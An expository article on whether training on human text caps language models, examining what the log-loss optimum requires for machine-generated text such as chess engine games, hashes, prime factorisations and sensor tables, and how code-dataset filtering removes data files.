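# Non-human-authored text in pretraining data and the limits of imitation

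## The argument that imitation caps a model, and the objection from non-human text

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers pretrain one by collecting an enormous body of text from web pages, books and code repositories and repeatedly adjusting the network to predict that text better. People wrote much of this text, but they only copied or published some of it, such as server logs, tables of sensor readings, program output, games between chess engines, machine translations and the writing of other language models. The generator of a text is whatever process decided its content. A text is non-human-authored when its generator is not a person, even if a person pasted it into the page.

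Non-human-authored text matters to an old dispute about how capable a language model can become. Some argue that a model trained to imitate people cannot surpass them. Others point out that the model also learns to imitate sources other than people.

### Prediction, log loss and sampling

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The training procedure then computes a penalty called the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is in bits. It is 0 bits if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, 1 bit if the probability was one half, and about 6.6 bits if it was one in a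 hundred.

Suppose that in the training text "tea" follows a certain phrase 75 percent of the time and "coffee" follows it the other 25 percent. A model that assigns those same probabilities has an average log loss of 0.81 bits. An even split gives a loss of 1 bit, and putting 99 percent on tea gives 1.67 bits, because the loss is 6.6 bits each time coffee appears. No split gives an average loss below 0.81 bits. The predictor with the lowest possible expected log loss, called the log-loss optimum, is therefore the one that gives every continuation its true conditional probability in the data. The 0.81 bits are irreducible loss, since the phrase doesn't determine which drink comes next. Researchers often report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens.

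To generate text from a model's predictions, a program draws one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The quality of this sampled output can differ a good deal from the quality of the predictions. For example, a model that perfectly predicts a bad speller's writing will misspell words when sampled. Operators can prevent most of the rarer misspellings by lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

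### Why imitation might set a ceiling

If people wrote every word of the training text, the model with the lowest average log loss would be a perfect model of human writers. Given the first half of an essay, it would assign each continuation a probability equal to how often the people who could have written that half would continue that way. A network that could also prove theorems beyond every living mathematician would not achieve a lower loss, because those proofs are not in the text. Its loss would even rise slightly whenever it put probability on a brilliant next step and the human author took the ordinary one. Training therefore stops rewarding improvement once the model matches human writers, and this limit is the imitation ceiling.

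In a short LessWrong post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, Cleo Nardo set out the argument fairly before attacking it. ("GPT-N" stands for any later and larger model in OpenAI's GPT series.) The argument is that nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so no web page contains it, and a model can therefore predict the web without having learned it. The same reasoning applies to skills. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, started from a similar expectation, that a model trained to reproduce human data might not outperform those humans at what they were trying to do, then looked for exceptions and found them in chess.

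The argument has to specify which humans set the ceiling. A model learns from millions of authors, and no author is at once a botanist, a tax lawyer and a Portuguese poet. One commenter on Nardo's post called it trivial that a system matching every expert in that expert's own field would be far more capable than any single person. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) develops this point, arguing that a model that mimics a sufficiently diverse group can outperform each member by combining what they separately know. A sensible defender of the ceiling concedes all of this but denies that the model can gain depth, meaning an ability that no contributor has in any field, or that no pooling of the contributors' abilities would yield.

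The claim also concerns pretraining alone. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task whether or not the solution resembles anything a person wrote. The abilities of today's finished systems are therefore poor evidence about the ceiling. Someone who believed in the ceiling would focus on reinforcement learning, and some well-funded people are doing so. Ineffable Intelligence, a startup cofounded by DeepMind veteran David Silver, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Investors have valued it at $5 billion.

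Laid out in steps, the argument rests on three assumptions:

- People decided the content of the training text.
- Predicting a writer takes no more ability than the writer has.
- Training does not produce abilities that fail to lower the loss.

A critic can dispute any of these claims. Some commenters on Nardo's post disputed the last, suggesting that a network might extrapolate past its examples or fail to pick up human quirks. Nardo disputed the claim about who decided the content.

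### Stockfish on the web

Stockfish is a free chess program that plays far better than any person. Nardo supposed that the web contains many games between copies of it. Each move in those games is a token or two of text, and the model incurs log loss on it as on any other text. A model that plays chess only as well as a strong human will often put its probability on the wrong move, because Stockfish found something the human would have missed. A model that could work out Stockfish's move would have lower loss. Achieving that lower loss therefore requires playing at Stockfish's level, even if a human typed the games onto the page.

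Nardo offered two definitions of "learning chess". Under the first, a model has learned chess if some part of its weights amounts to a chess engine. The second treats the model as a black box. The model is given a prompt stating that a game between two Stockfish engines follows, along with the moves so far, and the move it predicts is played. If this method plays superhuman chess, the model has learned superhuman chess in the only sense a user would care about. The mention of Stockfish matters because without it the game could be between two club players, and the best prediction of a club player's next move is a move a club player would make.

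Nardo claimed only that "humans wrote all the text on the internet" does not imply that a GPT can't learn superhuman chess. Nardo explicitly did not claim that a GPT would learn it, since the architecture might be unable to hold a good engine. Nardo suggested thinking of the whole universe as the author of the web, with humans as "just the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard."

This seems logically right, and one such page is enough to make the point. But Nardo's argument only establishes what the optimum would be like, not how close any trained model gets to it. The reward for better chess is proportional to the number of chess tokens, and a network has to use its limited capacity for many other things too.

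### Yudkowsky's two claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, took up the same question in April 2023 in "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators". He asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and argued that the difficulty of this task is not limited by the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. His examples fall under two claims, which the essay does not distinguish.

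One claim is that predicting an author is harder than being one. Someone asked to invent nonsense words can say anything, but an observer needs extraordinary knowledge of that person's mind to give the next word a 20 percent probability before hearing it. A predictor also has to work out which mistakes a person will make, though the person makes them without effort. And an author may spend an hour polishing a verse, but the model must predict each word of it in one pass through a fixed number of layers. These examples all involve human authors. If the claim holds, the assumption that predicting a writer takes only the writer's ability is false even for a training set with no machine output.

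The other claim is that some text has no human generator. Yudkowsky mentioned lists that give the product of two primes before the primes, hashes (short codes computed from a text) that appear before the text, the results sections of scientific papers, and news reports of events nobody could have foreseen. People put these on the web, but arithmetic, nature or the events reported determined their content.

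Only this second claim concerns non-human-authored text, and it should be kept separate from the first. If predicting people is already a superhuman task, then imitation does not cap a model at human level even when its training data contains no logs or chess engine output, and a capability the model learned from modelling people should not be attributed to machine output. Both claims also describe what the loss function would reward if resources were unlimited. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that very little follows from this about what a system with limited resources will learn.

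### People as next-token predictors

The claim about predicting authors can be at least partly tested by giving people the model's task on ordinary web text and measuring how well they do. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, using text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The models they tested are now only of historical interest.

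In the first of their two games, 60 people guessed the next token in random passages, seeing the right answer after each guess. The players were staff and advisers of the researchers' lab or members of a Facebook group, and were paid $30 an hour. They were right on 29 percent of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, scored 56 percent on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller, scored higher than every player. Practice helped little. The seven people who made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent.

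Accuracy counts only the top guess, whereas log loss depends on the whole spread of probabilities, and no person can write down 50,000 of those. The second game got at them indirectly. Write $h(y \mid c)$ for the probability a person would give to the true next token $y$ after the context $c$. Since a person's probabilities over all tokens $x$ add up to one,

$$h(y \mid c) = \left( \sum_{x} \frac{h(x \mid c)}{h(y \mid c)} \right)^{-1}$$

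and it is enough to know how likely people find the other tokens relative to the true one. The researchers showed 54 people a prompt with two candidates, the real next token and one that GPT-2-small had produced, and asked how probable it was that a given one was real. They collected 1,640 such comparisons and weighted them to stand in for the full sum. Human perplexity came out higher, which is to say worse, than that of GPT-2-small, a model of 117 million parameters. For a sense of scale, the paper also gives perplexities for three models on held-out text from another corpus, the Pile: about 29 for GPT-Neo-125M, 18 for a version with 1.3 billion parameters, and 12.5 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

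The perplexity result is less trustworthy than the accuracy result. It assumes that everyone shares the same probabilities, it covers only 120 prompts, and it let players choose from just eleven answers between 1 and 99 percent. Some players did not understand the scoring. As Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge, people who are bad at stating probabilities will look like bad predictors of language. The method also has an error in the other direction, since it tends to underestimate the loss of any predictor. The accuracy figures are affected by the fact that people don't naturally think in tokens. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. In the first version of the paper, they reported that people lost to a toy model with two layers. In the revised version, they make the comparison with GPT-2-small and allow that some people might beat medium-sized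 models with enough practice, though nobody has trained at this game for years the way professionals train at Go.

Even with those allowances, the result seems odd, because GPT-2 could not write a coherent page and every one of the players could. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that the tasks differ. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, but a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including variations in phrasing and punctuation that wouldn't affect a reader's judgment of the writing. A model can therefore be much better than humans at prediction and still much worse at writing.

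The gap in prediction has since widened. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, review studies that compare models' predictions with how long people look at each word or wait before moving to the next. Up to a point, better models matched human readers more closely. From about 2022 the relationship reversed, because newer models easily predicted words that slowed people down. Oh and Linzen attribute this to the models' memory. A model has probably retained the fact that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, which many readers have forgotten or never knew, and it can recall a name exactly from thousands of words earlier. They note that Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion words, while a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by the age of 12.

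So models already predict human-written text better than people do, which gives Yudkowsky's first claim some support. But the advantage that Oh and Linzen describe consists of knowing more facts and forgetting less, and the facts, such as where Elvis was born, were ones that somebody already knew. Someone who believes imitation caps a model, but accepts that a model can have more breadth than a person, can accept this too without giving up the argument.

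### What "beyond any human author" can mean

Machine output is supposed to make the difference in depth. Applied to depth, the phrase "beyond any human author" could mean any of three standards, some much harder to meet than others.

The lowest cap is the ability of an unaided person. Hardly anyone could predict the digits while reading a web page that lists the squares of ten-digit numbers, and no one could reliably predict Stockfish's moves by looking at the board. A network that did either using only its weights would have an ability that no author has unaided.

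With a computer and some time, the person can produce the squares in a moment. The chess moves take a download and a few minutes, and with the same version and settings the person can come close to reproducing the game. Almost by definition, predicting ordinary program output requires no more than a person with a computer can do, because someone with a computer made the text and running the program again produces the next token. The exceptions are pages that leave out something the program had, such as a random seed, and pages printed in an order that makes running the program forwards no help, such as a hash followed by its source text.

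The highest standard is what humanity can do with all its tools, including laboratories, telescopes and computers. A table of measurements doesn't exceed that standard, because one of those tools produced it. A model might exceed it by predicting the measurements before anyone had built the instrument needed to take them.

People who worry about the ceiling, or take comfort in it, usually want to know whether a model trained on text could do science or strategy that people with computers cannot, rather than whether it could beat unaided people at tasks like mental arithmetic. Stockfish games refute the ceiling as literally stated, because training on them rewards an ability that no author has unaided. They are much weaker evidence on the larger question, since a model that matched Stockfish perfectly would be doing what a free program already does on a laptop. Google DeepMind's report *From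 AGI to ASI* sets the threshold for superintelligence at the work of tens of thousands of experts over ten years, according to *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Those experts would have computers, so this threshold also compares a model with people who use them.

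## What the log-loss optimum requires for each kind of non-human text

Because the web contains Stockfish games, the best possible predictor of web text would have to play superhuman chess. Predicting other machine output as well as possible would require far more ability than that, or almost none. A list of random passwords requires only knowing that they are random. To sort these kinds of text, we have to separate the loss that no predictor can avoid from the loss caused by a model's own errors.

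### Irreducible loss and divergence

Write $p(y \mid c)$ for the true probability that token $y$ follows context $c$ in the data, and $q(y \mid c)$ for the probability a model gives it. The expected log loss is the average of $-\ln q(y \mid c)$ over all contexts and the tokens that follow them. Adding and subtracting $\ln p(y \mid c)$ inside that average gives

$$L(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[-\sum_{y} p(y \mid c)\,\ln p(y \mid c)\Big]}_{\text{irreducible loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\sum_{y} p(y \mid c)\,\ln \frac{p(y \mid c)}{q(y \mid c)}\Big]}_{\text{divergence}}$$

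The irreducible loss doesn't contain $q$, so changing the model doesn't affect it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the same identity and calls the irreducible loss the "Bayes-optimal loss". With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. In the tea-and-coffee example, the even split had a loss of 1 bit, of which 0.81 bits were irreducible and 0.19 bits were divergence.

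The irreducible loss depends on what the context contains. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) defines this minimum separately for each context length, and it falls as the context grows. For example, a file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, is predictable from the whole file. If the file is too long to fit in the model's context, the checksum becomes noise.

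The average covers fresh text from the same sources, not the training pages. A large enough network could reach zero loss on the training pages just by memorising them.

### What a small share changes

Suppose that a share $w_s$ of the tokens in a corpus comes from source $s$, and that the context always makes the source plain, as a header naming two chess engines does. Every context then belongs to one source, and the average splits up accordingly:

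$$L(q) = \sum_{s} w_s\,(H_s + D_s)$$

Here $H_s$ is the irreducible loss per token on source $s$ and $D_s$ is the model's divergence there. The formula doesn't tie the divergence on one source to the divergence on another, so a predictor with unlimited capacity could bring all of them to zero at once. Leaving any of them above zero would keep its loss above the minimum, however small that source's share, so even a single page of engine games among a trillion pages changes the optimum.

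The less of the corpus a source supplies, the less a model gains by predicting it better. If source $s$ supplies a share $w_s$ of the tokens, lowering the loss on it by $\Delta$ nats per token lowers the average loss by only $w_s \Delta$. Suppose engine games supply one token in 100,000, and a model gets better at chess and raises its probability for the engine's actual move from 30 to 50 percent. Its loss falls by about 0.5 nats on each of those tokens, and by 0.000005 nats on the average token. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained a model of about 405 million parameters on English web text to a loss of 2.88 nats per token. The chess improvement would be less than two millionths of that. A model could gain as much by lowering its loss by 0.005 nats on a turn of phrase that occurs once in every thousand tokens. Still, a corpus of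 15 trillion tokens would contain 150 million tokens of engine chess, and the total reduction in loss on them would be 75 million nats.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of training on this calculation. They supposed that networks learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, that skill $k$ matters for a fraction $f_k$ of tokens, and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from $b$ to $a$. A network that has learned the first $n$ skills then has an expected loss of

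$$L_n = \sum_{k \le n} a\,f_k + \sum_{k > n} b\,f_k$$

and learning one more skill is worth $(b-a)f_k$. They conjectured that well-trained networks learn skills in order of that worth. In a toy problem with 500 subtasks of very different frequency, their networks did learn the common ones first, roughly in order. A rare source may never get its turn: Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that below a critical share of the training mix, models memorised almost nothing from a small source, even after hundreds of repetitions.

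### When nothing on the page names the source

For a list of chess moves with no header, the best prediction is a weighted average of what each possible source, such as an engine or a club player, would do next:

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid c)\,p_s(y \mid c), \qquad P(s \mid c) \propto v_s\,P_s(c)$$

where $v_s$ is the share of documents that come from source $s$, and $P_s(c)$ is the probability that source $s$ would have produced the text so far. If one game in ten is an engine game, the odds start at 1 to 9. Ten moves that are each twice as likely from an engine as from a club player bring the odds to 1,024 to 9, or about 114 to 1. From then on the optimum predicts nearly what it would have predicted with a label.

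At the optimum, a missing label adds little to the loss. The overall probability of a document is at least $v_s$ times the probability that source $s$ gives it, so the missing label adds at most $\ln(1/v_s)$ nats. For a source that supplies one document in 100,000, that is 11.5 nats for the whole document, however long it is. But computing $P_s(c)$ for an engine requires judging how likely the engine was to play each move so far, which takes the same chess ability as predicting its next move. A model therefore has to learn the engine's chess to reach the optimum, even without the label.

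A page can also omit information that its source had. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built an artificial example in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. A program created a random table giving the probabilities of the next symbol after each of eight symbols, then used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The model saw the table with some entries missing and had to predict the sequence. The program had the whole table, so it never estimated anything, but the best predictor has to use the entries it can see and estimate the others from the sequence as it unfolds. The trained models' final loss matched the theoretical loss for doing both, so they had learned a procedure that the program generating their data did not contain.

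### Programs, engines and templates

When a page shows a program's input followed by its output, and the output depends only on that input, the output has an irreducible loss of zero. Examples include tables of squares, unit conversions, sorted lists and most error messages printed below the code that caused them. A model at the optimum must be able to carry out the computation or an equivalent one.

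Real program output often depends on things outside the text. Each line of a server log records a time, a visitor's address and the file that visitor asked for, and no rule fixes these in advance. A model at the optimum has to capture how traffic varies over the day and which files people tend to open after which others, which are mostly facts about people even though a program wrote the log.

If the missing information is a random seed, the irreducible loss can be tiny on text that looks like noise. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long stream of random-looking digits. A million digits from a generator with a 128-bit seed have a total irreducible loss of at most 128 bits, or 89 nats, because the seed determines every digit. A predictor with unlimited computation could compare the opening digits with the output of every possible seed, and after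 about forty digits usually only one seed would still match. A predictor that can't search $2^{128}$ seeds has a loss of 2.3 nats per digit, or 2.3 million nats in total.

Finzi and colleagues tried a version small enough to solve. They used Rule 30, which repeatedly updates a row of two-state cells, each according to its own state and its neighbours'. They ran it for four steps on 32 cells, hid the first $h$ cells of the starting row, and trained models to predict the result. The loss settled at $h$ bits, one for each hidden cell, but the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with $h$.

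A chess engine is a program whose main input, the position, can be worked out from the preceding moves. The irreducible loss on its moves is zero if the context also fixes the version, the settings and the amount of search. It is somewhat above zero if the context leaves these open, or if processor timing affected the search. The optimal predictor has to match the engine's moves, including its mistakes. A perfect chess player would have a higher loss, because it would put its probability on a different move whenever Stockfish made a mistake.

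Template text has fixed wording with blanks for a program to fill in, as in receipts, product listings and automatic weather bulletins. Gu and colleagues generated an especially pure example for their experiments. Their program invented people, drew a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random for each, and put each fact into one of five sentence patterns, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is St. Louis, MO." If the five patterns are equally likely, no predictor can have an average loss below $\ln 5$, or 1.6 nats, on the choice of pattern, and the random order of the five sentences adds $\ln 120$, or 4.8 nats. The city is unpredictable the first time a person appears, but if the same person appears throughout the data, the name determines the city and the irreducible loss on the city is zero. Reaching the optimum then requires memorizing the facts about every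 person, of whom there are 320,000 in one of these data sets, but it requires no reasoning.

Some blanks hold values that never recur. Finzi and colleagues cite configuration files full of random access keys, hashes and file paths as an example of text with almost nothing to learn. A random key of 32 hexadecimal digits has 89 nats of irreducible loss, the same as the million pseudorandom digits, but the best any predictor can do on the key is give each digit a probability of one in sixteen.

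### Translations and other models' writing

In machine-translated text, a person chose the subject and a program chose the wording. If the original is on the same page and the system always picks its highest-scoring output, the translation has no irreducible loss once the context shows which system made it. A model at the optimum would have to predict that system's exact wording, including its awkward phrases and errors, which a good human translator would often fail to do.

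When the document doesn't include the original, optimal prediction requires everything needed to predict the human author, plus knowledge of the system's habits. If the system adds no randomness of its own, the document as a whole is no less predictable than the original. But to reach the lowest possible loss, a model would have to infer which originals could have led to the words so far.

Language models usually add randomness through sampling. To reach the log-loss optimum on sampled text, a predictor must reproduce the sampling model's probabilities exactly, and its remaining loss is the average entropy of those probabilities. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) treats all next-token training as distillation, which normally means training one model to match the outputs of another. The "teacher" for ordinary text is the true probabilities in the data, while for text that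 another model wrote it is an actual model. The paper also reports that the average entropy of the open OLMo 2 models' predictions was about equal to their loss on the data they had last trained on. Text sampled from such a model at normal temperature should therefore be roughly as unpredictable, even to a perfect predictor, as human text was to the model. Text sampled at a lower temperature would be more predictable.

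Predicting another model's text can also be harder than generating it. Many current systems produce long private reasoning before they answer, and usually only the answer reaches the web. A predictor at the log-loss optimum must assign the right probabilities to the answer without the reasoning as input.

### Instrument readings

The atmosphere and the thermometer, rather than a program, generate a weather station's temperature readings. Physics determines the true probability of the next reading, given the text so far.

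Suppose a table lists temperatures to a tenth of a degree, and a model's forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ degrees. The loss per reading is then about $\ln(41\sigma)$, which is 4.4 nats for errors of two degrees and 3.7 nats for errors of one degree. Halving the error lowers the loss by $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, as long as the errors remain large compared with a tenth of a degree. The loss can keep falling until the forecast is as good as the preceding text allows, and nobody knows how good that is. The irreducible loss of a temperature table is therefore unknown, whereas that of a table of squares is zero.

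A model at the optimum would also have to account for the thermometer's faults, such as drift or sticking in frost. To predict a table of melting points for newly made compounds, it would need chemistry that is correct for those compounds, even if no chemist knows it yet.

### Hashes and primes, in both orders

Some computations are easy to run forwards and very hard to run backwards. For these, the order in which a page prints things decides what the predictor has to do, although it makes no difference to the total irreducible loss. For any two pieces of text $X$ and $Y$,

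$$H(X) + H(Y \mid X) = H(Y) + H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H$ is the irreducible loss on a piece of text, given whatever stands after the bar. Papadopoulos and colleagues give a small example, the 81 products of one-digit numbers written in the form A × B = CD. Read forwards, each factor costs $\ln 9$, or 2.2 nats, and the product is free. Now read 3 × 4 = 12 from right to left. The final 2 costs 1.91 nats, because 12 of the 81 products end in 2. The 1 costs 1.10 nats, because a third of those are 12 rather than 2, 32, 42 or 72. The 4 costs 1.39 nats, because four equally likely pairs give 12, and the 3 is then free. The total is 4.39 nats in both directions. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about perplexity for text in general. Trained models come close to this equality on English without reaching it. The English model with a loss of 2.88 nats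 had a counterpart that Papadopoulos and colleagues trained on reversed text, and that one ended at 2.902.

With hashes, the two directions are much further apart. SHA-256, a standard hash function, gives any text a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Suppose a page gives a short sentence followed by its hash, and the sentence has an irreducible loss of 100 nats. The hash adds nothing to the irreducible loss, because the sentence determines it. But a model that cannot compute the function can only treat all $2^{256}$ codes as equally likely, so its loss on the hash is $256 \ln 2$, or about 177 nats. Computing the function almost correctly doesn't help, because a single mistake yields unrelated digits. Computing it correctly only requires running a short public program, which takes a laptop a fraction of a millisecond.

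If the page prints the hash first, the optimal total loss is still 100 nats, but reaching it requires entirely different computation. Each plausible sentence has its own hash, so the hash accounts for all 100 nats and the sentence after it adds none. A predictor at the optimum would have to know which hashes belong to plausible sentences, and then recover the sentence from its hash. The only publicly known way to do this is to hash one candidate after another until something matches, and 100 nats corresponds to more than $10^{43}$ candidates. A model that can compute hashes but not invert them would have a loss of about 277 nats, with 177 on the hash and 100 on the sentence. It could lower this loss slightly by hashing the sentence with a few possible last words and comparing the results to the printed hash.

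Short secrets, however, can be recovered from their hashes by guessing. If a password has an irreducible loss of only 20 nats, about 500 million guesses cover the likely possibilities, and a laptop can try them all against a SHA-256 hash in minutes.

Multiplying primes is also easy to do but hard to reverse. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider documents that begin "The prime factors of m are" and then list two primes. A program can easily produce these at any size by choosing the primes, multiplying them, and printing the product before the factors. A next-token predictor is given the product first and has to factor it. If the usual assumption in cryptography is right, no efficient method can do this for large numbers. If the primes came first, the predictor would only have to multiply them.

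A real example of such a page shows RSA-896, a 270-digit product of two primes from a public series of factoring challenges. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, printed the number above its two 135-digit factors after finding them with Anthropic's Claude on September 19, 2026. A model that could not factor the number would have a loss of about 300 nats on the smaller prime, which is 135 digits at 2.3 nats each, less a few nats because the digits have to form a prime of roughly the right size. The other prime then takes only long division. However, a model trained on the page could remember the digits, especially if many sites copied them, so the ability to factor would lower the loss only on unfamiliar products.

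People with computers can factor some of the numbers that the predictor would have to factor. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, the public record on December 1 was still 896 bits, and the standard 2,048-bit size was unbroken. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, have found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) found that no laboratory had published a factoring algorithm, though there are rumours of a better method. A laptop can fill a page with 2,048-bit products and their factors in minutes, but nobody has publicly shown a way to predict those factors from the products.

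### Which kinds raise the optimum, and above whom

The table sets each kind against the two standards that matter most for the ceiling, an unaided person and people with computers.

| Text | Irreducible loss | What the optimum needs | Whose ability this exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program output after its input | None | Running the program | An unaided person's |
| Program output with a seed or input missing | At most that of the missing part | Inferring the missing part | People with computers, if there is too much to search |
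| Hashes or prime products before their inputs | No more than in the easy order | Running the program backwards | People with computers, if the inputs are large enough |
| Engine games | Close to none | Reproducing the engine's moves | An unaided person's |
| Template text with recurring facts | The choice of wording | Memory | An unaided person's |
| Random keys and passwords | All of it | Knowing that they are random | Nobody's |
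| Machine translation | At most that of the original | Reproducing the system's wording | An unaided person's |
| Other models' writing | The randomness of sampling | Reproducing the model's probabilities | An unaided person's |
| Instrument readings | Unknown | The best forecast the text allows | Possibly people with computers |

In most rows, the optimum requires predicting better than an unaided person but not better than people with computers, who can usually reproduce the text. Recovering a missing seed or reversing a hash would exceed what people with computers can do, because it requires searching more possibilities than any computer could. Predicting instrument readings might also exceed it, but because science is unfinished.

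The optimum is defined without any limit on computation, which makes it a poor guide to what training could produce for reversed computations. A trained network is a program, so if no feasible program can factor a 2,048-bit number, no network can either, however much doing so would lower its loss. The resulting excess loss would look like irreducible loss. Researchers commonly estimate irreducible loss by fitting a curve to the losses of larger and larger models and finding the level where it flattens, as in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). On a corpus of reversed hashes, that curve would flatten far above the true irreducible loss.

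Predicting the weather or a melting point faces no such barrier. Cryptography gives no reason to think that today's methods are close to the best feasible ones, and scientists keep finding better ones. If predicting non-human text could take a trained model past what people with computers already do, this would most likely happen with tables of measurements.

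## Data files, logs and tables: how much exists and how much filtering leaves

Most machine text, such as tables of measurements and program output, never reaches a model's training set. The people who prepare training data collect files and web pages, remove duplicates, filter out whatever looks useless, and decide how heavily to sample each source. Most of these steps exclude a far larger share of data files and logs than of ordinary prose or code.

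Published figures are in files at one step, bytes at the next and tokens at the end, though only tokens contribute to the training loss. The unit matters because data files are often very long, so a filter can keep most of the files and still remove most of the bytes.

### StarCoder's data files

Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) gave an unusually full account of these steps in *StarCoder*. StarCoder was a programming model from BigCode, an open collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow. The model is now outdated, but its data is still in use. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on a subset of StarCoder's files, and puts the full set at about 250 billion tokens, which works out to roughly 280 million tokens per gigabyte.

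BigCode started with 6.4 terabytes of openly licensed files from the code-hosting site GitHub. After the team removed near-duplicates, the largest format it had selected was JSON, which programs use to store and exchange data as labelled values. There were 338 GB of JSON in 17 million files, compared with 147 GB of HTML and 64 GB of Python. The team then kept only JSON files of 50 to 5,000 characters in which more than half the characters were letters. This removed about 70 percent of the files and 98 percent of the bytes, leaving 5.6 GB. The average file length fell from about 20,000 characters to about 1,200.

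The team sampled most sources in proportion to their size, but cut the weight of JSON further, to 1 GB, or 0.13 percent of the final mix, so that the model would learn the format "without wasting compute resources on memorizing the data in such files." Similar filters reduced YAML, a format that programmers often use for settings, from 28 GB to 3.8 GB, and the team then cut its weight to 1 GB as well. The filters removed only about a quarter of the YAML files, but 87 percent of the bytes.

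The team also cleaned up GitHub issues, the discussion threads in which people report bugs. Bots also post in these threads, and Li and colleagues observed that bot-generated issues tend to be long and full of logs and links. Deleting the bots' comments removed 17 percent of all events (actions such as opening an issue or adding a comment) and left 14.7 percent of the issues empty. People also paste logs into bug reports, and some of those logs survived, although the team cut long comments to 100 lines by removing the middle. Issues made up 7.1 percent of the final mix, and nobody has counted how much of that is pasted program output.

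BigCode deliberately kept program output in one part of its training data, the Jupyter notebooks. A Jupyter notebook is a document that alternates explanatory text, code and the results of running the code. BigCode turned 669,000 of them into sequences of text, code and result, which came to 6 GB, or 0.78 percent of the training data. Where several blocks of code ran in a row, it kept only the last result. Program output is an unknown fraction of the 0.78 percent, which also includes the text and code.

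### Later code collections

BigCode built a much larger collection, The Stack v2, for its next model (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024). To remove files written by programs, BigCode dropped any file that a standard detection tool classed as generated or that had a phrase such as "automatically generated" in its first five lines. Other rules dropped JSON and YAML files of more than 512 lines and files with long stretches of encoded data. Another dropped nearly all plain text files, keeping only those with names like "readme" or "requirements", so it would remove a server log saved as a text file whatever the log contained.

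For 32 popular languages, the collection shrank by a third between deduplication and training, from 784 million files to 528 million, and its size fell by 70 percent, from 6,457 GB to 1,923 GB. Part of the data removed was ordinary code, since Java and JavaScript both ended up at almost exactly 200 GB.

The bot filter removed only 3 percent of issues this time. Lozhkov and colleagues compared this with the 17 percent in StarCoder, although the 17 percent was a share of events, and the closer match is the 14.7 percent of issues that ended up empty. They attributed most of the difference to pull requests (proposals to change a project's code), which attract many bot comments and were not in the new issue data.

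*OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an even steeper cut in its collection, RefineCode. Nearly 75 percent of the GitHub files it started with were exact copies of others. The size and percentage given for HTML in the paper's table of languages imply totals of about 37 terabytes after deduplication and 3.2 terabytes after filtering. XML, another format for labelled data, went from 1,934 GB to 13 GB and from 61 million files to 3 million. The team excluded some formats entirely, including CSV (the usual format for tables of numbers), checksums and chat logs.

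| Collection | Format | GB after deduplication | GB after filtering | Bytes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | JSON | 338 | 5.6 | 2% |
| StarCoder | YAML | 28 | 3.8 | 13% |
| StarCoder | Python | 64 | 60 | 94% |
| StarCoder 2 | HTML | 2,420 | 99 | 4% |
| StarCoder 2 | SQL | 281 | 36 | 13% |
| StarCoder 2 | Python | 233 | 192 | 82% |
| RefineCode | XML | 1,934 | 13 | 0.7% |
| RefineCode | Python | 493 | 271 | 55% |

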